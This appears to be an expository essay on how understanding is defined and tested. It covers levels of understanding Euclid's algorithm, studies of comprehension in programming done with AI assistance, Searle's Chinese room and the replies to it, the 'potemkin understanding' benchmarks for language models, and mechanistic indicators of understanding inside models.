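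One of their test cases was Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left over. For 24 and 15 this takes four divisions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
24 &= 1\times 15 + 9\\
15 &= 1\times 9 + 6\\
9 &= 1\times 6 + 3\\
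6 &= 2\times 3 + 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the answer is 3, the last one before 0. The method works because any number that divides both 24 and 15 also divides their difference, 9, and any number that divides both 15 and 9 also divides their sum, 24. The pairs 24 and 15, and 15 and 9, therefore have the same common divisors, and the numbers get smaller at every step.

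The table gives a question that Reid and Vempala use for each level, slightly reworded, with an answer.

| Level | What the person can do | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get the right result in simple cases | What is GCD(24, 15)? | 3 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show each step | Find GCD(462, 948) and show the steps. | 948 = 2 × 462 + 24; 462 = 19 × 24 + 6; 24 = 4 × 6 + 0; the GCD is 6 |
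| 3. Representation | Give instructions that work for any input | Write a function that finds the GCD of any two integers. | Code for the repeated division above |
| 4. Exemplification and explanation | Find an example with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Which whole number below 55 needs the most steps when paired with 55? How did you choose it? | 34, because the numbers then shrink as slowly as possible |
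| 5. Extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning | Say what changes if the algorithm or the input changes | If x is greater than y, does GCD(2x, y) always need more divisions than GCD(x, y)? | No |

The Level 4 answer comes from the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Starting from 55 and 34, the remainders are 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In nearly every division the smaller number goes into the larger only once, so the algorithm needs eight divisions. No other number below 55 needs as many when paired with 55.

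One counterexample is enough to answer the Level 5 question. With x = 3 and y = 2, GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions, because 3 divided by 2 leaves 1, and 2 divided by 1 leaves 0. Doubling x gives GCD(6, 2), which takes only one, because 2 divides 6 exactly. The claim is sometimes true, since GCD(4, 3) takes two divisions and GCD(8, 3) takes three. Someone who understands the algorithm well could add that doubling x reduces the number of divisions when it makes x a multiple of y.

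Reid and Vempala regard the first three levels as shallow because a fixed script could reach them all. But with enough patience, a person who can only carry out the algorithm could also answer the questions at Levels 4 and 5. She could try all 54 numbers below 55 and pick the one that took longest, or test small values of x and y until the claim failed. Asking how she chose her number guards against this at Level 4. Level 5 requires only a counterexample, so the answer x = 3 and y = 2 doesn't show whether she knows why the claim fails for those values.

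The definition of Level 5 is also much more demanding than the question. It requires a person to determine whether any other algorithm always gives the same output as Euclid's. In the early 1950s, Henry Rice proved a theorem that implies no mechanical procedure can do this for every algorithm. So no computer program can fully reach Level 5 as Reid and Vempala define it, and probably no person can either. A test can only sample the comparisons a person might have to make.

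### The trial with students

Reid and Vempala tested the scale on 34 students from algorithms courses, 24 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Each received five questions, one for each level, on either Euclid's algorithm or the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network such as a system of pipes. Average scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth. Doctoral students did better overall, but the difference was statistically significant only on the last two questions. This is consistent with nearly everyone who has taken the course being able to carry out the algorithm, and further study mainly improving deeper understanding.

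But these results cover only 23 of the 34 students. Reid and Vempala left out those who said they didn't understand the algorithm and those who answered fewer than half of the questions. All 11 were undergraduates, almost half of the undergraduate group. The remaining undergraduates were probably stronger than average, so the trial may understate how far ahead the doctoral students were. The excluded students were also the most likely to have reached only the lowest levels, so their results would have been useful for testing whether people acquire the levels in order.

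As with Bloom's taxonomy and the van Hiele test, falling average scores show that the later questions were harder, but not that the levels are cumulative. Reid and Vempala say that the levels do not formally follow from one another, although their definition of Level 3 requires the first two. Fatigue may also have lowered the later scores if students answered the questions in order.

None of the published sample questions requires students to use Euclid's algorithm in a new domain, so the scale is of little use for measuring far transfer. The algorithm also works for polynomials, for example. Dividing $x^2-1$ by $x^2-3x+2$ leaves $3x-3$, which divides $x^2-3x+2$ exactly, so the greatest common divisor is $x-1$, ignoring constant factors. A student could answer all five questions about whole numbers without realizing that the algorithm needs only a kind of division whose remainders keep getting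 simpler.

Reid and Vempala also gave the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, including code. Much stronger models have since replaced them. The models wrote code better than they traced the algorithm, while the students were better at tracing, so whether Level 2 or Level 3 was harder depended on who took the test. One reason may be that code for such well-known algorithms was common in the models' training text. By the scale's definitions, a model that writes the function perfectly but makes mistakes in tracing it hasn't reached Level 3.

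On another question, the students did better than the models instead. The question asked for a network in which the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm would have to send flow along exactly six routes, one after another. Six of the nine students described a network with six separate routes from start to finish, and the other three didn't attempt the question. None of the models' answers needed six routes. The students who answered probably didn't need to run the algorithm in their heads, because they understood the overall effect of its steps.

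### Finishing a program without understanding it

A programmer who writes every line of a program usually learns a good deal about how it works. A language model can now write much of the code, so a finished program is weaker evidence that the programmer understands it. Several experiments published in 2026 tested people's comprehension after they completed a task with this kind of help.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short tasks. Each participant solved one task alone and one with a chat program that could write code, and only read the description of the third. Participants had to revise any solution that failed the researchers' checks. They didn't know that a comprehension test would follow. For the test, the researchers planted errors, such as a minus sign in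 place of a plus, in both of each participant's solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and participants had to find them.

| | Wrote alone | Wrote with AI help | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

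With the chat program, people spent about ten minutes less writing and half a minute more searching, though they also missed more errors. Their comprehension of the code they wrote with help was between their comprehension of their own code and of unfamiliar code. Both solutions had already passed the researchers' checks, so success on the task can't explain the difference.

Memory may explain why people found more errors in code they had written alone, however. Someone who remembers typing a plus will notice a minus without thinking about what the code does. People found about 124 of the 140 errors in code they had written alone and 112 of the 140 in code written with help. They said they remembered the original code for about 59 per cent of the errors they found in the code written alone and 34 per cent of those they found in the code written with help. That leaves roughly 50 errors found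 some other way in the code written alone and 74 in the code written with help, so the advantage of writing code alone appears to come from memory. This doesn't mean that people who had help reasoned better, because someone who remembers the right line doesn't need to work it out.

Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have measured recall. They note that people who rated their understanding of a solution higher also found errors faster, although self-ratings are an unreliable guide to understanding. They also summarise other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz. In another, 15 people performed better with AI help but understood the existing code no better. In a third, with 21 people, there was no major difference in comprehension.

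People can also finish a task with help and understand almost nothing about the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. They worked with an AI agent, a program that can write and run code by itself. The trap was that the data didn't record who had left. Left to itself, the agent would invent a definition of leaving and then use the same information to predict it. For example, if it counts everyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, it can "predict" departures almost perfectly from hours and meetings, but we can't learn anything about real employees from the result.

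The researchers scored how complete each person's work was, then interviewed them about how their model worked and whether they had noticed the missing data. The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30 per cent of the required output on average, while the 11 who understood it least had completed 76 per cent. Two designers produced complete work but scored zero for understanding, and one data scientist got full marks for understanding but completed only an eighth of the task.

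This study was small and didn't assign people to different levels of understanding, so it can't show that understanding slows work down. But people had only half an hour, so examining the data left them less time to finish. The scoring may also have widened the gap. The researchers excluded questions about parts of the work that a person hadn't reached, so someone who had built less had less to explain.

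### Extending a program

Programmers often have to add features to code they have already finished. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this ability separately from comprehension. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave some students an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements.

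All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions asked which names appeared in the code, and others showed two versions that did the same thing and asked which one the student had used. The rest asked what an extract was for, or what would happen if it changed. For example, one asked what would happen to the message showing whose turn it was if its label changed in one file but not the other.

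| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent versions is theirs | 59% | 96% |
| What an extract is for | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it changed | 74% | 75% |

The largest difference was on the question about equivalent versions, where the agent group did little better than guessing. That question tests memory for wording, like the choice between "carpet" and "rug" in Fletcher and Chrysler's experiment. The agent group also did much worse at saying what their code was for, which is closer to a test of understanding.

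The two groups did equally well on questions about the effects of a change, so the agent group seems to have lost no causal understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents understand what a website does but not its code. General knowledge of web programming may also have been enough. The question about the label showed students the relevant code, so someone who had never seen the program could have answered it. Such a question tests causal understanding of web pages in general, but not of the student's own program.

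How well students completed the game barely predicted their comprehension scores once the researchers controlled for background knowledge and type of assistant. In the chatbot group, students with more background knowledge built better games. In the agent group, nearly everyone built a good game, so it was hard to judge a student's skill from the result. But background knowledge predicted comprehension in both groups.

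In the last part of the experiment, students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game, including a new way of winning by occupying all four corners. Everyone now had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, Balepur and colleagues estimated that the agent group gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. These estimates are less certain than the overall comparison, because the researchers could randomly assign the type of assistant but not how well students understood the code.

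Equal scores on the new features therefore don't show that the groups understood their programs equally well. A student may find it easy to add a "reset" button because she knows the code well, or because the code is tidy enough that she doesn't need to. Giving everyone the same program to extend would remove differences in the code, but then the task would no longer measure how well people can build on their own work.

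## Whether passing the tests is enough: the Chinese room and language models

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes someone who answers every question correctly but, Searle argues, understands nothing. A student who answered every question on a subject correctly would usually convince an examiner that she understood it.

Searle's targets were programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People who read this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the term *strong AI* for the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He had no objection to *weak AI*, which treats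 programs only as tools for studying the mind.

### The person in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, they are background information, a story and questions about the story. He follows rules, written in English, for which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He becomes so good at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way, and from outside the room his Chinese and English answers look equally good.

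The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran the right program would understand Chinese.
3. The person in the room runs the program, and his answers are perfect.
4. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

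The details of the program don't matter, because a person could follow any formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also covers a later version, in which Searle argues from axioms. The axioms are that programs are purely formal (syntactic), that minds have contents (semantics), and that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle concludes that programs are not enough for minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than by what it is made of.

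Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English stories well, French ones less well, German ones less well still, and Chinese ones not at all. But he says that a computer's understanding "is zero", like a car's or an adding machine's, rather than partial, like his understanding of German.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Defenders of strong AI answered that the person is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. On this *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Searle responds that the person could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who Searle argues still wouldn't understand Chinese.

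A defender can say that one head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

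Searle's answer infers that nothing inside the person understands Chinese because the person doesn't. That kind of inference isn't always reliable. A woman's immune system can distinguish a virus it has been exposed to before from a new one, although she can't. Searle would presumably say that immune systems don't literally recognise anything. But the Chinese system could give an excellent answer in Chinese if someone asked it what a hamburger is, and whether it literally understands is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

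The main evidence that the system doesn't understand Chinese is therefore the person's own report, in English, that he understands none of it. If people asked him in Chinese whether he understands the language, he would hand out symbols that mean he understands it perfectly. People are poor judges of how well they understand zippers, but it is harder to doubt someone who says he can't read a language at all. A defender of the view that the system understands can still reply that the person is reporting only on the part of himself that speaks English.

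The *robot reply* is that the program lacks a connection to the things its symbols stand for. If the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and limbs, it could connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He also imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Here too Searle looks for understanding in the person, so his response won't persuade someone who accepts the systems reply.

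Searle grants that people would rightly credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human being and they knew nothing else about it. He thinks they should stop doing so once they learned that someone inside it was following rules for manipulating meaningless symbols. On this view, good answers are evidence of understanding, but other evidence can outweigh them.

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, take nearly the opposite position. They characterise a person's understanding by the outputs that person gives for relevant inputs, as judged by a "verifier" who may be mistaken. They also let the tester choose what counts as part of the test-taker, so a man who relies on a notebook for his physics can count as one subject with the notebook and another without it. By this standard, the person with the rule book understands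 Chinese, but the person without it doesn't. This agrees with the systems reply, but only because of how they define understanding, so it gives Searle no reason to change his mind.

### Understanding one thing in terms of another

The computer scientist William Rapaport agrees that computers only handle symbols, but he thinks this can be enough for meaning. His example in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (2018) is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, and Keller wrote that she then grasped what the word meant.

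According to Rapaport, no water entered Keller's mind. Her brain received two sets of nerve signals, one for the word and one for the water, and she connected them. Let SYN be the set of her internal representations of words, and SEM the set of her internal representations of things. The link between "water" and water belongs to neither set. But it is a relation between members of the combined set

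$$U = \mathrm{SYN} \cup \mathrm{SEM}$$

so it is part of the syntax of $U$. For Rapaport, the meaning of a word is a relation between symbols, some of which play the part of things.

He also holds that people understand one thing in terms of another they already understand. In one of his examples, a computer program had to work out the meaning of "brachet" from a passage about King Arthur's court and background knowledge, such as that only hounds bay and only valuable things are wanted. In the passage, a white brachet chases a deer into the hall, a knight carries it off, a lady says it is hers, and it bays at the knight. The program inferred that a brachet was a small, white, valuable hound that could bite, bay and hunt. The Oxford English Dictionary defines it as a kind of hound that hunts by scent.

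The program thus understood brachets in terms of hounds, which it already had to understand in terms of something else. This chain can't go on forever, so it has to end with something understood in terms of itself, through the relations among its own parts. Rapaport calls this *syntactic understanding*. A chess player understands a bishop in roughly this way, by how it moves and what it can capture, without needing to know about the church.

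Cem Bozşahin objected that the chain must end in something other than symbols. Rapaport replies that symbols and things can swap roles. He grew up in New York City and didn't see a real rabbit until much later, so until then the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits were all the content he had. Another objection is that he uses "syntax" too broadly. The signals from Keller's wet hand already represented something to her, while the squiggles represent nothing to the person in the room. Calling both syntax hides the difference that matters to Searle. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, similarly argues that Rapaport's case against Searle convinces only someone who already accepts strong AI.

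The two positions differ on parsing. The person in the room takes in the form of the story but not its literal content, and couldn't say whether it was about a restaurant or a war. The guest who recites the householder's explanation of the circuit breaker understands more than he does, because the guest at least knows what a kettle is. Searle holds that following rules for symbols is no understanding at all, rather than a low level of it, and that following more rules would not change that.

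For Rapaport, the relations among symbols are the lowest level of understanding. The other levels rest on it by definition, because each thing has to be understood in terms of something already understood. The person in the room has begun to understand, and adding symbols that represent things, such as those from a camera, could take him further. Understanding at the lowest level can be good. A grandmaster may understand the bishop only through its relations to other pieces, and still understand it very well.

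### Why a few questions are enough for people

Searle assumes that the person's answers are perfect, but an examiner has right answers to only a few questions, from which she infers how someone would do on the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this inference is justified. They argue that it works for people because people misunderstand things in only a few regular ways.

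Leap years make a simple example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. Some people think every fourth year is a leap year, and others think century years never are. Suppose these are the only mistakes people make.

| How someone understands leap years | 1900 | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | yes | no | yes |
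| Every fourth year | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Every fourth year except century years | no | no | no | yes |
| Every year from 2000 onwards | no | yes | yes | yes |

An examiner needs to ask only about 1900 and 2000, because a person who gets both right must be using the correct rule. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone* set. They describe an *interpretation* of a concept as a function $f$ that says of each possible example or definition whether it is valid. If $f^*$ is the correct interpretation and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, a keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

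$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

The last row of the table is a counterexample to the inference. Nobody thinks that every year since 2000 has been a leap year, but a test-taker who did would answer both keystone questions correctly and get 2023 wrong. There are $2^{100}$ ways to answer yes or no for a list of 100 years, and two right answers still leave $2^{98}$ of them. The examiner can ignore the wrong ones among these only if the test-taker makes the mistakes that people make.

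A language model has what Mancoridis and colleagues call *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages, when it passes the keystone questions without interpreting the concept correctly. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for language models if the models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways as people. Strictly, the models need only avoid mistakes that people never make, so the exams would still be valid if the models made fewer kinds of mistake than people.

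### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by treating a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The researchers then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly by asking it to classify examples, produce its own under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

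In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
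| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. These were yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed every time would be wrong about half the time, and doubling turns this into a rate of 1. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the doubled figure estimates the share of questions it guessed. The researchers did not double the other two rates, because a model is unlikely to produce a haiku, for example, by luck. Classifying has the highest published rate, although the models made the fewest errors on it.

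A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers. The doubled figure is legitimate, but it makes the three rates hard to compare. The post wrongly halves all three, which makes the models look twice as good at producing and editing examples as they were.

The post's other, more serious criticism is that Mancoridis and colleagues assume a person who can define a haiku understands haikus, when students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often people would have failed the same tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites evidence that people who can state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistake a number like 798 for an odd one. The A students who couldn't solve the problem of the block falling onto a spring would also have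 had no trouble stating the conservation of energy.

Some of the tasks would be hard even for people who knew the concept well. One asked for a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which a player chooses one action with a given probability. In such an equilibrium, players choose at random between actions and neither can do better by changing the odds. If Player 1 must choose his first action 30 per cent of the time, Player 2's payoffs have to leave her indifferent between her own actions. Payoffs of 7 for matching his first action, 3 for matching his second and 0 otherwise would work, since each of her actions is then worth 2.1 on average. Player 1's payoffs need similar care. Many students who could define the equilibrium would get this wrong without pencil and paper. Two of the seven models failed every time they had to produce a game theory example.

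Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the failures in their study, such as the poem, are ones that people who understand the concept wouldn't make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This only modestly improved the models' chance of answering ten further questions correctly, which is hard to explain if the only problem was that definitions are easy to memorise.

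They also checked whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept. They asked a model to produce an example or a counterexample, then separately asked it to classify the result as one or the other. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time (an average of 0.22 on a doubled scale like the one for classifying). GPT-4o did so 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, less than 2 per cent.

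Another test had each model write questions about a concept, answer them and mark its own answers. The average failure rate, again multiplied by two, was 0.62. But the two models that contradicted themselves most on the other test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were among the three that did best on this one. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, they should have ranked the models more similarly.

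### What later models do

The seven models in the main study date from 2024 and January 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026, but other researchers have found similar gaps. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's lives and scored, from 1 to 5, how well they understood each situation and how well they worked out what it allowed the person to do. Every model scored higher on understanding the situation, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was 5 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, and 28 to 37 per cent for the four weakest. If the potemkin gap also shrinks as models get stronger, it should be much smaller now than in 2025.

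The gap may also not be fixed for a given model. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that models could often recognise what someone believes without applying this to a question about the person. The size of the gap depended on the model and the task, and worked examples or further training closed part of it. The students who solved the radiation problem only after a hint had also failed to use something they had learned. In both cases, improvement after help doesn't show how much the student or model knew before it.

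Testing models on definitions can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed a few essential words from correct definitions and asked models whether the result was right. In 78 cases, both of the models that reason at length accepted a faulty definition that a simpler model rejected. They seem to have filled in the missing words from what they already knew, as knowledgeable readers do with gaps in a text. Accepting a faulty definition may therefore be a sign of knowing more about the term.

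The clearest evidence on the newest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four slight variations, and the researchers kept only ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

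The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on single answers and 92.4 per cent on all 16. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If they had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time, since $0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$.

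These errors don't fit the idea that a model either has a concept or lacks it. In 61 to 85 per cent of the groups where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one of the four versions and got the other three right every time. Failing one version only weakly predicted failing another. A potemkin is supposed to show that a model misinterprets a concept, but a model that counts the mugs correctly every time in three of four pictures may simply misread the fourth. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception.

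People aren't perfectly reliable either. For each group, four people answered one of the versions, and they were right 90.8 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four got right. The researchers didn't ask them to answer 16 times, but if their errors were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's errors may be concentrated too. Even so, the drop from 97 to 86 per cent doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people.

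Kelly and colleagues do support the premise that models err differently from people. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

A tester could respond by looking for keystone questions that suit models. This would be possible if models, like people, went wrong in a few regular ways. Different models share many mistakes. In one group of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's in published psychology experiments, also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. But because failing one version of a question is such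 weak evidence of how a model will do on the other versions, passing a few questions may also be weak evidence that it would pass the rest.

### Looking inside the model

Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, describes three ways to find out whether a system understands: test its behaviour, ask it, or examine how it works inside. Asking is unreliable. ChatGPT said in February 2026 that it didn't understand the text it produced, but its developers train it in what to say about itself. In practice, nobody can observe people's mental representations, but researchers can record and change every number inside a language model.

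In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose grading a model's understanding by what researchers find inside it. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Their three tiers concern concepts, facts and principles. The tiers depend on how a model does something, unlike Reid and Vempala's levels for algorithms, which depend on what someone can do.

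At the tier of concepts, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that they called a Golden Gate Bridge *feature*. It became active when a text mentioned the bridge, in whatever language or wording, and also for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. To test whether the feature affects the model's output or merely accompanies talk of the bridge, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked what its physical form was, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature thus affects what the model writes, though such an extreme setting doesn't show how much it contributes in ordinary use.

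At the tier of facts, a model connects concepts with one another. It might complete "Michael Jordan is a" with "basketball player" only because those words often occur together. Beckmann and Queloz credit it with understanding if it connects a representation of Jordan to a representation of basketball players. This tier also covers tracking changes. Defays describes a small model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody told it about the board, but researchers found that it had an internal record of which squares were occupied and used it to predict the next move.

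At the tier of principles, a model replaces many separate facts with one rule that yields them all. Beckmann and Queloz draw on research into *grokking*, in which a network that seems to have only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network saw fewer than a third of them in training. It ended up representing each number as an angle on a circle and adding by rotation, using the identity

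$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers and $w$ sets how far one hour turns the hand. Such a mechanism is called a *circuit*. It is much more compact than a table of sums, so it is also deeper by the measure of compression that Queloz and Beckmann later proposed.

The tiers are only partly cumulative. A model can't connect Jordan with basketball players without representing both, so facts depend on concepts. But the clock network no longer needed its memorised sums once it had the circuit, so the principle could replace the facts.

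Facts can also be less connected than the scheme suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the "reversal curse", in which models that learn that A is B often fail to infer that B is A. A model may be able to name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. A person who knew the fact could normally do both. A connection that works in only one direction is a weak kind of understanding, and the three tiers don't distinguish it from a stronger one.

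In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) also defines understanding by what is inside a system. The system must have an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and its understanding comes in degrees. But he argues that the understanding in most neural networks is "fractured", meaning that they rely on many fragments that each work in a limited range, with few general principles to unite them. A single circuit can cover all of clock addition because the problem is small and tidy. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, but if they are like other networks, the highest tier may describe only small parts of what they do.

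Researchers' expectations may also lead them to find the organisation they are looking for. Defays warns that the patterns people can interpret may not be the ones that matter most in a system with billions of numbers. Researchers can partly check whether a feature matters by strengthening or weakening it, since changing an irrelevant one would have little effect. This test can't reveal patterns that nobody has thought of.

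Beckmann and Queloz point out that simple mechanisms survive alongside sophisticated ones. A language model may have a circuit for addition and still answer a familiar sum from memory, so it makes little sense to place the whole model on one tier. The grade applies to the mechanism that produced a particular answer, and a tester would have to find out which mechanism that was. The same may be true of a physics student who uses a principle on one problem and a remembered formula on the next.

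None of this would persuade Searle. He considered a program that copied the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replied that a person could reproduce the same pattern by opening and closing valves in water pipes. Since neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he concluded that copying the pattern isn't enough for understanding. A feature or a circuit could also be reproduced in pipes. For Rapaport, by contrast, a representation of a bridge that gets its meaning from its connections to other representations is what we should expect to find inside a system that understands.
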